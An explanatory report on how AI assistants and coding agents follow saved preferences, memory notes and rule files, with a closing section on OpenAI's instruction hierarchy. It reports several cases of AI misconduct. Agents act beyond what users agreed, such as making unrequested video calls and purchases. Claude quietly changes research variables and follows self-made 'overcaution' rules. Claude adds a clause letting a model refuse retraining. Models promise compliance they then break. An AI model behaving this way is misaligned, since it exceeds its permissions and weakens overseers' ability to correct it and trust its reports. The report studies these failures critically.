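context sensitivity = sum of (z at work × z in personal life) ÷ number of preferences that differ between the two

change tracking = sum of (z before the change × z after it) ÷ number of preferences that changed

Because of the multiplication, a pair counts only if both choices are right. An assistant that always chooses the same setting would score zero on context sensitivity, however often that setting suited the user. Ten preferences have two settings and four have three, so random choices would give a selection accuracy of (10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) ÷ 14, or 45.2%.

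A model can choose *Terse* and still write a long reply, so the benchmark scores behaviour separately. A Gemini model rates from 1 to 5 how well the assistant's reply and actions fit the user's preference, without seeing which setting the assistant chose. This report counts a score of 4 or 5 as honouring the preference. Claude Sonnet 5 rated 418 of the probes again, and its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.76. That is fairly good agreement, but both models could be biased towards replies that people would rate differently.

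Three of the four memory systems use retrieval, which means they search their store for text similar to the user's latest message and show the model up to ten results. Simple RAG stores the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS store notes extracted from them. In the fourth, file memory, another model condenses old conversations into one document, and the assistant reads all of it every time.

### How little the memory systems delivered

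The four models that played the assistant were GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all four, the results were as follows:

| Condition | Selection accuracy | Context sensitivity | Change tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
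| Oracle | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After 99 sessions, an assistant with any of the retrieval systems chose no better than one with no memory of the user. File memory closed only about a fifth of the gap between no memory and the oracle condition. Its gain was 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), but the interval covers only chance variation among the probes for these four users. The gain was about 20 points for one user and less than 5 for another, so the average for other users could easily be higher or lower.

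To find out why retrieval didn't help, Li and colleagues examined the text the model had received just before it chose. They sampled 112 probes for each memory system and had two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether that text contained a preference that applied. The text contained one in 7 of 334 probes with the three retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory. Retrieval usually returned records of earlier tasks instead, such as what the user had asked for and when.

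In one example, the assistant had sent a user a reminder at work without being asked, and the user had objected. All four memory systems stored the objection. Later, the assistant had another possible reason to contact the user. With file memory, GPT-5.6-Sol received the objection and correctly stayed silent. Simple RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the objection, so the reminder looked like a precedent for sending another. Mem0 and MemOS returned notes about other events. With these three systems, the model chose to contact the user.

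Similarity search is poorly suited to this kind of preference. A message about a delivery resembles earlier messages about deliveries, but a complaint about interruptions doesn't mention deliveries. The researchers traced only two such cases through all the stores, so they can't say how often Mem0 and MemOS had saved the right note but failed to find it. Simple RAG, however, stores every message, so its search must have missed whatever the model didn't receive.

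The same problem affects arrangements that a user has explicitly agreed to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. The user either accepts it or changes the subject, and months later a situation arises where it would apply. In one scenario, the assistant offers to handle future returns without checking first. A memory system called A-Mem saved both the offer and the user's answer, but when the user later asked about returning four scarves, neither was among the five notes it retrieved. Three of the four models asked for confirmation whether or not the user had agreed, and Gemini went ahead in both cases.

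Overall, A-Mem's stored notes showed whether the user had agreed in 94% of cases, but the notes it retrieved never did. A short "yes, do that" has no words in common with a later request about scarves. Chen and colleagues also traced where each wrong decision had gone wrong:

| Memory system | Lost when saving | Lost in retrieval | Reached the model, which still acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
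| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |
| None, full history in the context | 0% | 0% | 71% |

In the remaining errors, the model acted wrongly without such evidence or the cause was unclear. The 71% means that with the full history, where no information could be lost before reaching the model, the model itself caused most of the errors. The percentages are shares of each system's errors, so they don't show which system made the most errors.

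A rule about the assistant's manner is safest where the product always shows it to the model, such as in custom instructions. Neither study tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as sold to the public. A summary that the assistant reads in every conversation is more like file memory than like the retrieval systems, but a search of past chats has the same weakness as the retrieval systems.

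### Rules applied in the wrong place

With file memory, an applicable preference reached the model in 54% of the sampled probes. If the model had used those preferences as well as it did in the oracle condition and fallen back on its default in the other probes, its selection accuracy would have been about 76%, rather than the actual 59.2%. This estimate is rough, because the preferences that made it into the file may not be typical. But it suggests that a preference is much less useful to the model somewhere in a long document than stated on its own.

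Part of the shortfall came from applying preferences too widely. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant with file memory applied the preference from one situation to the other in 26.9% of cases. Without memory, it matched the wrong preference by chance in 6.0% of cases. One user had asked it, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule and a later correction from work as a narrow exception. At work the user wanted all topics in one organised reply, but three of the four models chose to take them one at a time in every run.

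The file did help assistants keep up with changes, scoring more than twice as high on change tracking as having no memory. It scored lower on context sensitivity than having no memory, though that difference could be due to chance. Condensing a conversation seems to preserve what the user wants better than it preserves when they want it. Outside this benchmark, *BenchPreS* finds that models which follow preferences more strongly also apply them more often where they don't belong.

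A model can make this mistake even when the limit is in its context. In a scenario from Chen and colleagues, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls, and the user agrees "for calls with Leah only". Given the entire conversation, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah. Three of them also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking, including DeepSeek's model, which mentioned the restriction while breaking it.

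Memory systems can also record an assistant's suggestion as the user's preference. In another scenario, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignores this and asks about a passport. LangMem stored the suggestion as a preference, and all four models later bought an audiobook on that basis without checking. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. An unwanted result may therefore come from the assistant following an instruction the user never gave.

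### When the model has the right preference

The oracle condition is the closest MemPABench comes to a standing instruction. The model's prompt contained the correct setting and a definition of it, which is roughly what a user provides by filling in custom instructions. In the ordinary conditions, the assistant had to infer the user's preferences, mostly from the simulated user's reactions.

Models then chose the right setting almost every time. Of 1,344 final probes, only eight ended with a wrong choice, and all eight wrong choices matched the model's default. Another five counted as failures because the model used the tools incorrectly after choosing correctly. For most settings the behaviour followed the choice as well. But five settings did much worse than the rest:

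| Setting | What the user wants | Replies that honoured it after a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Hide* | The answer without the reasons for it | 38% |
| *Terse* | The answer in the first sentence, with at most one addition | 50% |
| *Iterative* | A question about one missing detail at a time | 61% |
| *Structured* | Questions about all the missing details before any action | 74% |
| *Low* number of options | One recommendation and no alternatives | 77% |

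Together, these five settings passed in 60% of the probes where the model had chosen correctly. The other 25 settings in use, including *Detailed*, passed in 95%.

Between the no-memory and oracle conditions, correct choices for the five settings rose from 33% to 96%, but replies that honoured the setting rose only from 24% to 59%. The other 41% of replies failed even though the model had been given the user's preference, and wrong choices can account for at most 4 of those 41 percentage points. Of the five points of failure, nearly all the rest fall under the one where the model accepts the instruction but does not carry it out.

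The same few lines of text moved the choice by about 3.9 on the log-odds scale, but the behaviour by only about 1.5. These are averages over different settings, so neither figure measures a single habit. The difference makes sense because the model makes its choice once, from a short list of labels, just after reading the right one. To keep a reply short, the instruction has to hold at the end of every sentence, much as a ban on em dashes has to hold at every pause.

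One user wanted no explanations at work, and HY4-Preview correctly chose *Hide*. In the benchmark, the model writes its reasons in a separate field, and if it has chosen *Hide*, a program removes that field before the user sees the reply. The program worked as intended, but the model had also given three reasons in the reply itself, under the heading "Why that day:". Gemini gave the reply the lowest score. This failure is particularly clear because nothing was missing from the model's context, no other instruction called for reasons, and the model had just chosen the correct setting.

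The same user asked Qwen3.8-27B what head office required for an equipment purchase above $600. Using file memory, the model correctly chose *Terse* and planned "one compact block, with at most one supporting note". Its answer then explained when the rules came out and who they covered, listed six steps and ended with a warning. The user complained about its length. A model's stated plan is therefore poor evidence of what it will do. The same applies to the replies on OpenAI's forum in which ChatGPT confirmed that it would avoid em dashes.

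Some failures are more debatable. When a user who wanted a single recommendation asked which desk lamp to buy, HY4-Preview recommended one and justified the choice by comparing it with a smaller model from the same maker. That counts as naming an alternative under the scoring rules, so the reply got the lowest score. Many people would find the comparison useful. The simulated user complained about it, but both the user and the judge used definitions written for the benchmark. A looser definition might have raised the 77%, but it would hardly help a six-step answer given to a user who wanted one sentence.

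### The lean towards long answers and guesses

Models mostly failed either by saying more than the user wanted, with *Hide*, *Terse* and a low number of options, or by asking too little and guessing the missing details, with *Iterative* and *Structured*. In one probe, a user asked for calendar time to visit a framing shop without giving a day or time. HY4-Preview chose *Iterative*, which required it to ask for one detail and then the other. Instead, it treated the request as complete, made the entry and told the user it had filled in two things itself.

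Li and colleagues connect both tendencies to earlier research on how companies train assistants. When raters compare two answers side by side, the longer one has more chances to include something they value, and reading the extra text takes little effort. A model trained on many such comparisons can learn to favor length itself.

Guessing can arise in a similar way if the score covers only one reply. A rater can judge the result of a guess at once, and the guess may be right, whereas a question helps only once the user has answered it, after the scoring has finished. One study that the researchers cite therefore trains models to ask questions by taking later turns of the conversation into account. MemPABench doesn't examine how its four models were trained, so this explanation of their behaviour is likely but not proven by the benchmark.

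The no-memory condition shows how strong some defaults are. GPT-5.6-Sol chose *Detailed* in all 24 probes about length. In every probe about emotional engagement, all four models chose the setting that calls for opening with a comment on the user's feelings. When a user raised several topics at once, the models chose to handle all of them together at least 93% of the time. A user who likes these defaults would notice no problem with an assistant that remembered nothing, which is partly why selection accuracy was close to 50% without memory.

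For one of the four users, both preferences about information flow went against the defaults, at work and at home. Without memory, the models made the right choice in none of the 48 probes that tested these preferences, compared with 45 in the oracle condition. General ability doesn't seem to help much. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest general intelligence index score of the three models that had one, and the lowest selection accuracy across the memory systems. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and no Claude or Gemini model played the assistant.

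### How this compares with a saved instruction

The oracle condition is easier than everyday use. The model receives a single preference, exactly defined, at the moment it matters, in a short session. A real user's "keep it short" may be one of ten rules, and the model has to keep following it through a long chat full of long answers. But the oracle text describes what the user prefers, and the model might follow a direct order more often. Li and colleagues didn't test different wordings, so it is unclear whether a firmer instruction would have raised the 59%.

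Feng and colleagues also gave a model plain statements of preferences, and 16% of the failures they examined remained. That figure isn't comparable with MemPABench's 41%, because it covers failures that survived several attempts at repair, while the 41% covers all replies for the five hardest settings. Together, though, the two figures make it unlikely that better memory alone would get assistants to follow saved instructions. Better memory could still help a great deal, since an assistant that never receives a preference can follow it only by luck.

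Training can address the rest. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on answers it had written with the reminder. On subjects left out of the fine-tuning, it then followed preferences better without a reminder than it had with retrieval. The study tested recommendations, and nobody has shown that the same method would stop a model from explaining itself.

Software can also check a decision before it takes effect. Chen and colleagues added a record of what the user had agreed to and a program that checked it before any consequential action. With LangMem as the memory system, the share of matched pairs in which Qwen acted on an accepted proposal and asked about an ignored one rose from 21% to 51%. This works best for actions such as sending an email, which a program can recognise and block. Reasons and extra advice are harder to stop because they are ordinary sentences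 in the reply, and the program that removed the separate field for *Hide* could not detect them there.

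## Coding and tool-using agents: stating a rule or enforcing it in code

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, often for many steps without supervision. A program can check those edits and commands, which makes coding agents good for testing whether AI models follow standing instructions. Developers save these instructions in a rule file, a text file kept with the project's code. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. Typical rules cover how to test the program, how to name things and which tools to use.

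The agent loads the rule file at the start of every session, much as ChatGPT adds custom instructions to every conversation, so nothing has to be retrieved. But the file needs the right name. Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imports it, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). If a developer switches to Claude Code and keeps only AGENTS.md, the model may therefore never receive the rules.

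Agents do much worse with rules they have to look up. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies for work done with AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted the rule, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI 77% of the time.

Other policies required the agent to refuse the work or hand it off, and no agent did either unprompted. Even with the rule quoted in the prompt, none of the four agents handed the work off, and only Codex with GPT-5.5 ever refused, 10% of the time. Companies train these agents to finish tasks, so declining one probably goes against a particularly strong default.

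### How often agents follow rule files

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured compliance in real projects. They collected 621 rule files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made while those files were in force. A language model wrote short scripts to check whether a commit complied with an instruction. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit.

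Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never, leaving only 8.3% in between. About a quarter of the instructions had just one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits also scored 0% or 100%. If agents had a 60% chance of obeying any instruction in any commit, independently, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would score 0% or 100%, so random slips can't explain most of the failures.

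The scripts may account for some of the split. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction required. The most common error was treating an example from the rule file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which could make every commit fail. The scripts also checked whole files instead of just the agent's changes, so old code that broke a rule could count against the agent repeatedly. And an agent that always follows a rule may be doing what it would have done without the rule.

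McMillan's experiment avoids that last problem with a rule that Claude Code wouldn't follow by accident. Every new or changed function had to begin with the comment "// @tracked". Without a rule file, Claude Code didn't write this comment in any of 1,669 functions. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6. They varied the length of the rule file from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position in it, whether the text was spread over several files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these changes made a detectable difference, though the evidence is stronger for length and contradiction than for the other two.

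Compliance tended to fall as Claude Code wrote more. Each further function in a session lowered the odds of the comment by about 5.6%. The decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. A steady 5.6% drop in the odds would take an agent from 95% compliance on its first function to about 89% on its fifteenth. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, but it resembles Freeburg's finding that GPT-4.1 kept to a ban on em dashes less well in longer essays.

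Following a rule can also make the work worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word rule file. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which stop a program from carrying out the same request twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for these keys. Codex made the keys a requirement anyway. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict between the rules. The tests gave priority to the task, and someone who gave priority to the keys might have judged that only Codex obeyed the file.

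### The same statistics, shown or applied

A rule file leaves every decision to the model. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) tested having a program outside the model decide which tool a personal agent should use. If a user asks for a cappuccino, for example, several coffee-ordering services could fill the order, and the right one depends on the user's habits.

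They simulated 50 users and 60 tools, with six tools for each of ten subjects. Each user made 500 requests, about 90% of which didn't name a tool. A small program learned from the user's reactions which tools they liked. It used a bandit algorithm, which gives each tool a score:

score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus makes the program try tools it has little evidence about, and shrinks as evidence builds up. In one condition, the prompt included percentages calculated from these scores and an instruction to prefer the highest, unless the user had named a tool. In the other, the program picked the tool with the highest score, and the model only checked whether the user had named one.

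Regret measures how much worse a series of choices turned out than the best possible series. Here the right tool earns 1 point and any other earns 0, so

regret = (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂) + … + (1 − r₅₀₀)

where each r is the points earned on one request. This is simply the number of wrong choices. The users had favourites but didn't want them every time, so no method could get close to zero.

| Model | No information about the user | Statistics shown to the model | Statistics applied by code |
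|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 377.5 | 369.6 | 264.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 376.7 | 309.6 | 255.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 375.5 | 327.1 | 256.8 |

Qwen did hardly better with the statistics in its prompt than with no information about the user. Applying the statistics in code resulted in about 105 fewer mistakes.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the program learned only from tools the agent had tried, so a model that ignored the percentages also gathered worse data. But worse data can't explain the whole gap. In another version of the test, where each user had one fixed favourite per subject, the program working with GPT-5.2 identified the right favourite in 94.1% of cases. Yet the model chose correctly in only 53.1% of the final test requests when it was shown the percentages, compared with 86.9% when code made the choice.

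Gan and colleagues also tried firmer wording with Qwen. They gave the model a rule to follow "exactly, no exceptions" and told it that it "MUST" select the tool with the highest percentage. Regret fell from 366.1 to 339.5, about a quarter of the way to the 262.1 that code achieved in the same run. On requests that named no tool, the model still departed from the top choice 68.8% of the time, down from 86.7%. Picking one of six tools at random would depart from it 83% of the time, so the original wording had almost no effect. When the user did name a tool, the firmer rule reduced the model's accuracy from 96.4% to 89.2%.

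The paper goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that a model which generates text by probability can't reliably carry out a fixed rule, however the prompt is worded. The firmer wording was tested only on Qwen, which is far from the strongest model, and in Jeripity Venkata's experiment all five models followed an instruction to answer only from a document essentially every time.

Code that enforces a user's usual choice does so even when the request calls for a different one. When the researchers rewrote the requests so that each described something only the right tool could do, Qwen made 35.7 mistakes with no information about the user, while the method that applied the statistics in code made 216.3. Enforcing a preference in code works best when the request doesn't indicate which option the user wants.

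### A written procedure that mostly worked

One user's experience suggests that a prompt can do more than the tool-choice study implies. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes experiments run with Claude in which an offhand remark, or a question meant for later, would lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without mentioning it. Breunig couldn't tell which change had caused the result, so he had to find the changes and repeat the run.

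Breunig then wrote a skill instructing Claude to base hypotheses on observations, keep the variables fixed and try one change at a time. This "largely fixed" the problem. GPT and the Chinese model GLM had caused similar trouble.

The account gives no before-and-after counts, but it is some evidence that prompts can help. The skill may have worked better than the percentages because it supplied a missing instruction. Claude hadn't been told to change one variable at a time, so it had been guessing what Breunig wanted. Following the percentages, however, required a model to set aside its own judgement of which tool suited the request.

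Breunig was responding to complaints that Claude was sabotaging people's machine learning research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports Anthropic's reply that some of these cases looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. An Anthropic spokesperson suggested asking Claude to review and remove such rules. These rules can conflict with the user's own instructions, and the user may never have seen them.

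*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives another example of an unrequested change. Claude Opus 5.5 was writing prompts for documents meant to make a model more willing to accept correction, and it added a clause that let the model decline changes it found abhorrent. In later tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. Claude later suggested a reason for the clause, but Breunig warns against relying on such explanations because a model will usually apologise even for a good decision.

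### A line against long answers

A prompt line can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic launched it on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic had found no problem with the line in weeks of internal testing.

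Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality for other reasons, and Anthropic was investigating. It ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed that the new line had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Anthropic didn't report how much shorter the answers were. It says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which may be why a word limit hurt its code. A developer who writes "be brief" in a rule file could cause a similar loss and would be much less likely than Anthropic to notice, because a 3% drop is only visible over hundreds of tasks.

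Another cause was a product bug unrelated to how well Claude followed instructions, so rewording a rule file could not have fixed it. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the product deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of only once, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Willison later reported that the prompt had shrunk by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' work. The possible drop in quality is another reason to move a prohibition out of the prompt if a program can enforce it.

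### What code can enforce

Some coding agents let developers attach a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before a command. A hook can block a forbidden command even if the model issues it. In Dhuri's experiment, a filter outside the agents blocked all 11 forbidden requests the agents sent through it.

Voria and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of a rule file a program could check. Of the 14,902 instructions they extracted, 44% were explicit and described something visible in the finished work. They obtained a script for 62.9% of those, or 28% of the total. Since only about 70% of the scripts tested the right thing, the true share may be closer to 20%.

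But code can enforce some rules that it can't check afterwards. For example, a user might tell the agent to run the linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. Running it leaves no trace in the files, so a script can't tell later whether the agent obeyed. The project can instead run the linter itself and reject any commit that fails.

| Standing instruction | What a program can do | What it can't judge |
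|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | Find each one and replace it | Whether the new sentence reads well |
| Never run a certain command | Refuse to run it | Whether another command does the same damage |
| Change one variable at a time | Compare the settings with the last run and stop if two differ | Whether the change is worth testing |
| Keep answers short | Count the words | Whether the answer leaves out something important |
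| Ask before acting | Require approval for listed actions, such as payments | Whether an unlisted action needs approval |
| Be friendly without gushing | Block a few stock phrases | Whether the tone is right |

The program also needs to recognise everything the rule covers. A filter for a user with a peanut allergy could block any recipe containing the word "peanut". It would miss satay sauce unless someone had listed it, and would reject a recipe described as peanut-free. The model is more likely to recognise which dishes contain peanuts, so the filter is more useful as a second check than as a replacement for the note.

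Tone is even harder to enforce in code, because there is no specific word or command to check for. A second model can judge the reply and send it back, but it has its own trained dispositions and may favor the same gushing style. A list of risky actions covers only some of the cases where an agent should ask the user a question. If a user requests "the usual report" and there are two, the agent should ask which one, but no list can anticipate that. The models tested in MemPABench often guessed missing details even when the prompt said that the user preferred to be asked. Compliance with instructions like these has to come from the model's own behavior, which can be improved through clearer wording or changes to rewards and training data.

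## The instruction hierarchy and the rank of a saved note

When an assistant ignores a saved instruction, it may have reverted to a habit, or it may have followed a rule that outranks the user's instruction. The reply can look the same either way, so one has to know the instruction hierarchy the company intended to tell which happened. OpenAI publishes its hierarchy in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

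| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | The Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The Model Spec and whoever built the app | OpenAI and the developer |
| User | The Model Spec and the person using the app | OpenAI, the developer and the user, if they do so explicitly |
| Guideline | The Model Spec only | The same people, even by implication |
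| No authority | The assistant's own messages, tool outputs, files and quoted text | Anyone, unless a higher instruction lends the text authority |

The table follows the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Much of each revision concerns teenagers, and the notes mention no change to the levels.

### Defaults that yield and rules that don't

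Most of the Model Spec defaults that a saved note would affect are at the two lowest levels with any authority, user and guideline. A hint from the user is enough to override a guideline. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Users can also override user-level defaults, but only with a clear instruction. By default ChatGPT shouldn't insult people, but it should roast a user who asks for it.

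OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why some defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, should change only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". For example, a user who seems to hold strong political views should still get a balanced answer until they ask for something else.

One line in the Model Spec appears to prevent saved instructions from changing these defaults. In ChatGPT, "customization, personalization, and localization" should never override anything above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. Taken literally, this means custom instructions could change ChatGPT's tone but couldn't stop it from presenting both sides of an argument.

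OpenAI probably doesn't mean this commitment to cover the user's own choices. In one of its examples, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides any more. The model agrees and adds that the user can ask for the same in future conversations. Objectivity is a user-level default, so the example makes sense only if a standing instruction can override it. OpenAI's 2026 article also describes the commitment as a limit on what the company puts in system messages.

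### How a note gets filtered out

The assistant is supposed to work out which instructions apply to a request in roughly this order:

1. Collect the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each one the level of the section or message it came from.
3. Discard any that conflict with the wording or the intent of a higher one.
4. Discard any that a later message at the same level has replaced.
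5. Discard any that look like a mistake, such as a sentence with a missing "not".
6. Follow the rest, and tell the user if one of them is impossible.

The instruction hierarchy assigns authority by message type, and a product could pass custom instructions to the model in more than one type of message. OpenAI describes these instructions as direct guidance from the user, so they presumably have user authority.

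That makes the fourth step important, because a saved note is already there when the conversation starts, and anything the user types has the same rank but comes later. If the note asks for short answers and the user asks for a detailed explanation of their mortgage, they should get a detailed one. It is less clear how long the next answer should be. When the assistant can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards treating earlier context as relevant, but by then both the note and the mortgage request are earlier context.

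### Three notes

Suppose a user has saved three instructions: "no em dashes", "never suggest rest" and "never mention emergency services". Whether ChatGPT should follow them depends on the situation as well as the note.

| Note | Situation | Most relevant rule | Level | Should the note prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | ChatGPT writes an email | Write clearly and directly | Guideline | Yes |
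| Never suggest rest | The user is coding late at night | Don't try to wrap up the conversation | User | Yes, and the rule agrees with it |
| Never suggest rest | The user shows signs of mania | Don't encourage mania | Root | No |
| Never mention emergency services | The user feels low but isn't in danger | Offer crisis resources when appropriate | User | Yes |
| Never mention emergency services | The user's kitchen smells strongly of gas | Try to prevent imminent harm | Root | No |

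The Model Spec's guideline on clear writing asks for correct punctuation, which is possible without em dashes. Unless a developer's instructions require them, no higher-ranked instruction overrides the user's saved note against em dashes, so using one in the email breaks OpenAI's own rules. Training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that is inconsistent with the Model Spec, and OpenAI says it treats this as "a serious bug".

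Under the sixth step, a model that can't reliably avoid em dashes should also say so. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line, and the model suggests that they double-check the count. By that standard, when ChatGPT promised to avoid em dashes and then used them, in replies posted on OpenAI's forum, it was wrong both to use them and to make the promise without admitting it might fail.

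ChatGPT could also apply the note too broadly. Suppose the user pastes in an essay full of em dashes and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling. Under a user-level default, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change. The note is explicit and could override that default, but the user probably meant it to cover ChatGPT's writing, not their own. The best response is to correct the spelling, leave the dashes and offer to replace them.

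**Never suggest rest.** In an ordinary work session, this note adds little to OpenAI's defaults. Under those defaults, ChatGPT shouldn't try to end a conversation unless the user has shown signs of wanting to, and it should avoid unprompted personal comments. If ChatGPT gave repeated bedtime reminders like Claude's, it would break both defaults, even if the user had saved no note.

Another guideline allows the assistant to raise a concern when the conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. The assistant should do this briefly and then respect the user's decision, never becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". That might permit one remark at three in the morning, but because this is only a guideline, the saved note is enough to rule that remark out.

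The exception comes from a root-level section. OpenAI's example is a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The model is supposed to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, instead of looking up flights. A saved note can't change this, because users can't override root-level rules.

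The word "rest" may not be essential, though. The rule forbids encouraging mania, and a reply could follow it by declining to search for flights and urging the user to call a friend or a doctor. Another example suggests that a reply should depart from the user's instructions only as far as safety requires. If a user asks about sending anthrax by post and demands an answer in iambic pentameter, the correct reply refuses in iambic pentameter. The safety rule overrides the request but not the instruction about form, which does no harm. Someone with all three notes should therefore get a gas leak warning without em dashes.

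**"Never mention emergency services."** In OpenAI's model answer for the gas leak, the assistant tells the user to consider leaving at once and then contacting the emergency services or the gas supplier. The assistant should only give advice. If a user reports a stranger lingering outside their home, the assistant is right to tell them to call the emergency services, but it oversteps if it announces that it is contacting the police itself.

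The danger has to be fairly clear before the rule applies, so a vague possibility of harm isn't a good reason to override the note. In two examples about a video call, the user walks away from a pan on a lit stove. The assistant should stay silent in the first example but speak up in the second, where dark smoke appears.

A milder note, "never tell me to see a doctor", can change which disclaimer ChatGPT gives, but it can't remove disclaimers altogether unless the developer allows that. For medical, legal and financial questions, the Model Spec calls for a short disclaimer that the assistant isn't a professional, a recommendation to seek qualified help when appropriate, or both. This default is at the developer level, which ranks above the user. If someone with that note asks why they get dizzy when they stand up, ChatGPT can honour it by saying only that it isn't a professional.

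### Whether the assistant should admit to the conflict

When an assistant deliberately departs from a saved note, it should usually tell the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as a violation, because it misleads the user about why they didn't get what they asked for.

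This gives users a rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If ChatGPT suggests rest and acknowledges that the user had asked it not to, it has probably weighed the note against something else. If it doesn't acknowledge the request, it has more likely reverted to habit. The sign isn't dependable, though. ChatGPT might not mention the note because a developer has marked the conflicting instructions as confidential, or because it would be strange to open with a remark about the user's settings in an emergency. A model can also invent a justification for a slip.

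### Notes the model wrote and notes from a tool

Users write their own custom instructions, but ChatGPT and Claude write many of the memories they save. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, neither the assistant's own messages nor tool outputs have any authority. A memory that the model wrote last month and retrieves through a search today would therefore seem to have no authority.

Text without authority can gain some from a higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI illustrates this with a customer service assistant for a fictional shop called Acme. In a message to the model, the developer quotes the customer's saved communication preferences and tells the model to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its replies. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discounts the customer wants.

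When the customer asks for free shipping, the assistant should refuse and end with the thank-you line. Granting free shipping is a violation, and so is refusing without the thank-you line. The second violation is close to reversion, because the assistant has been given a valid style preference but writes its usual reply.

The preference has authority in this example because of the sentence that introduces it, so a wrapper can raise or lower the rank of everything a user has saved. LangChain's wrapper includes an instruction to treat memories as reference material, which leaves them with no authority as instructions. The same memories would be binding if the wrapper instead included an instruction to follow the user's saved style preferences.

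A memory's lack of authority shouldn't matter much for style. "Contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override a guideline, and a memory that the user dislikes em dashes is user history. ChatGPT should leave them out even if the memory counts only as information.

A saved note's rank matters more for user-level defaults, such as objectivity. If a memory summary records that someone "prefers one-sided arguments", it doesn't show whether they asked for them or the model inferred the preference from a few chats. Only an explicit instruction overrides the objectivity default, so a user who wants one-sided arguments is better off asking for them in custom instructions.

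The rank of a saved note matters most for permissions. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent may act only within limits that both it and the user understand, and it needs the user's approval to exceed them, even when doing so would seem to be in the user's interest. The personal agents that Chen and colleagues tested often recorded a proposal as confirmed when the user had ignored it. Such a record would give the agent no permission under these rules, because the user had not agreed to the proposal.

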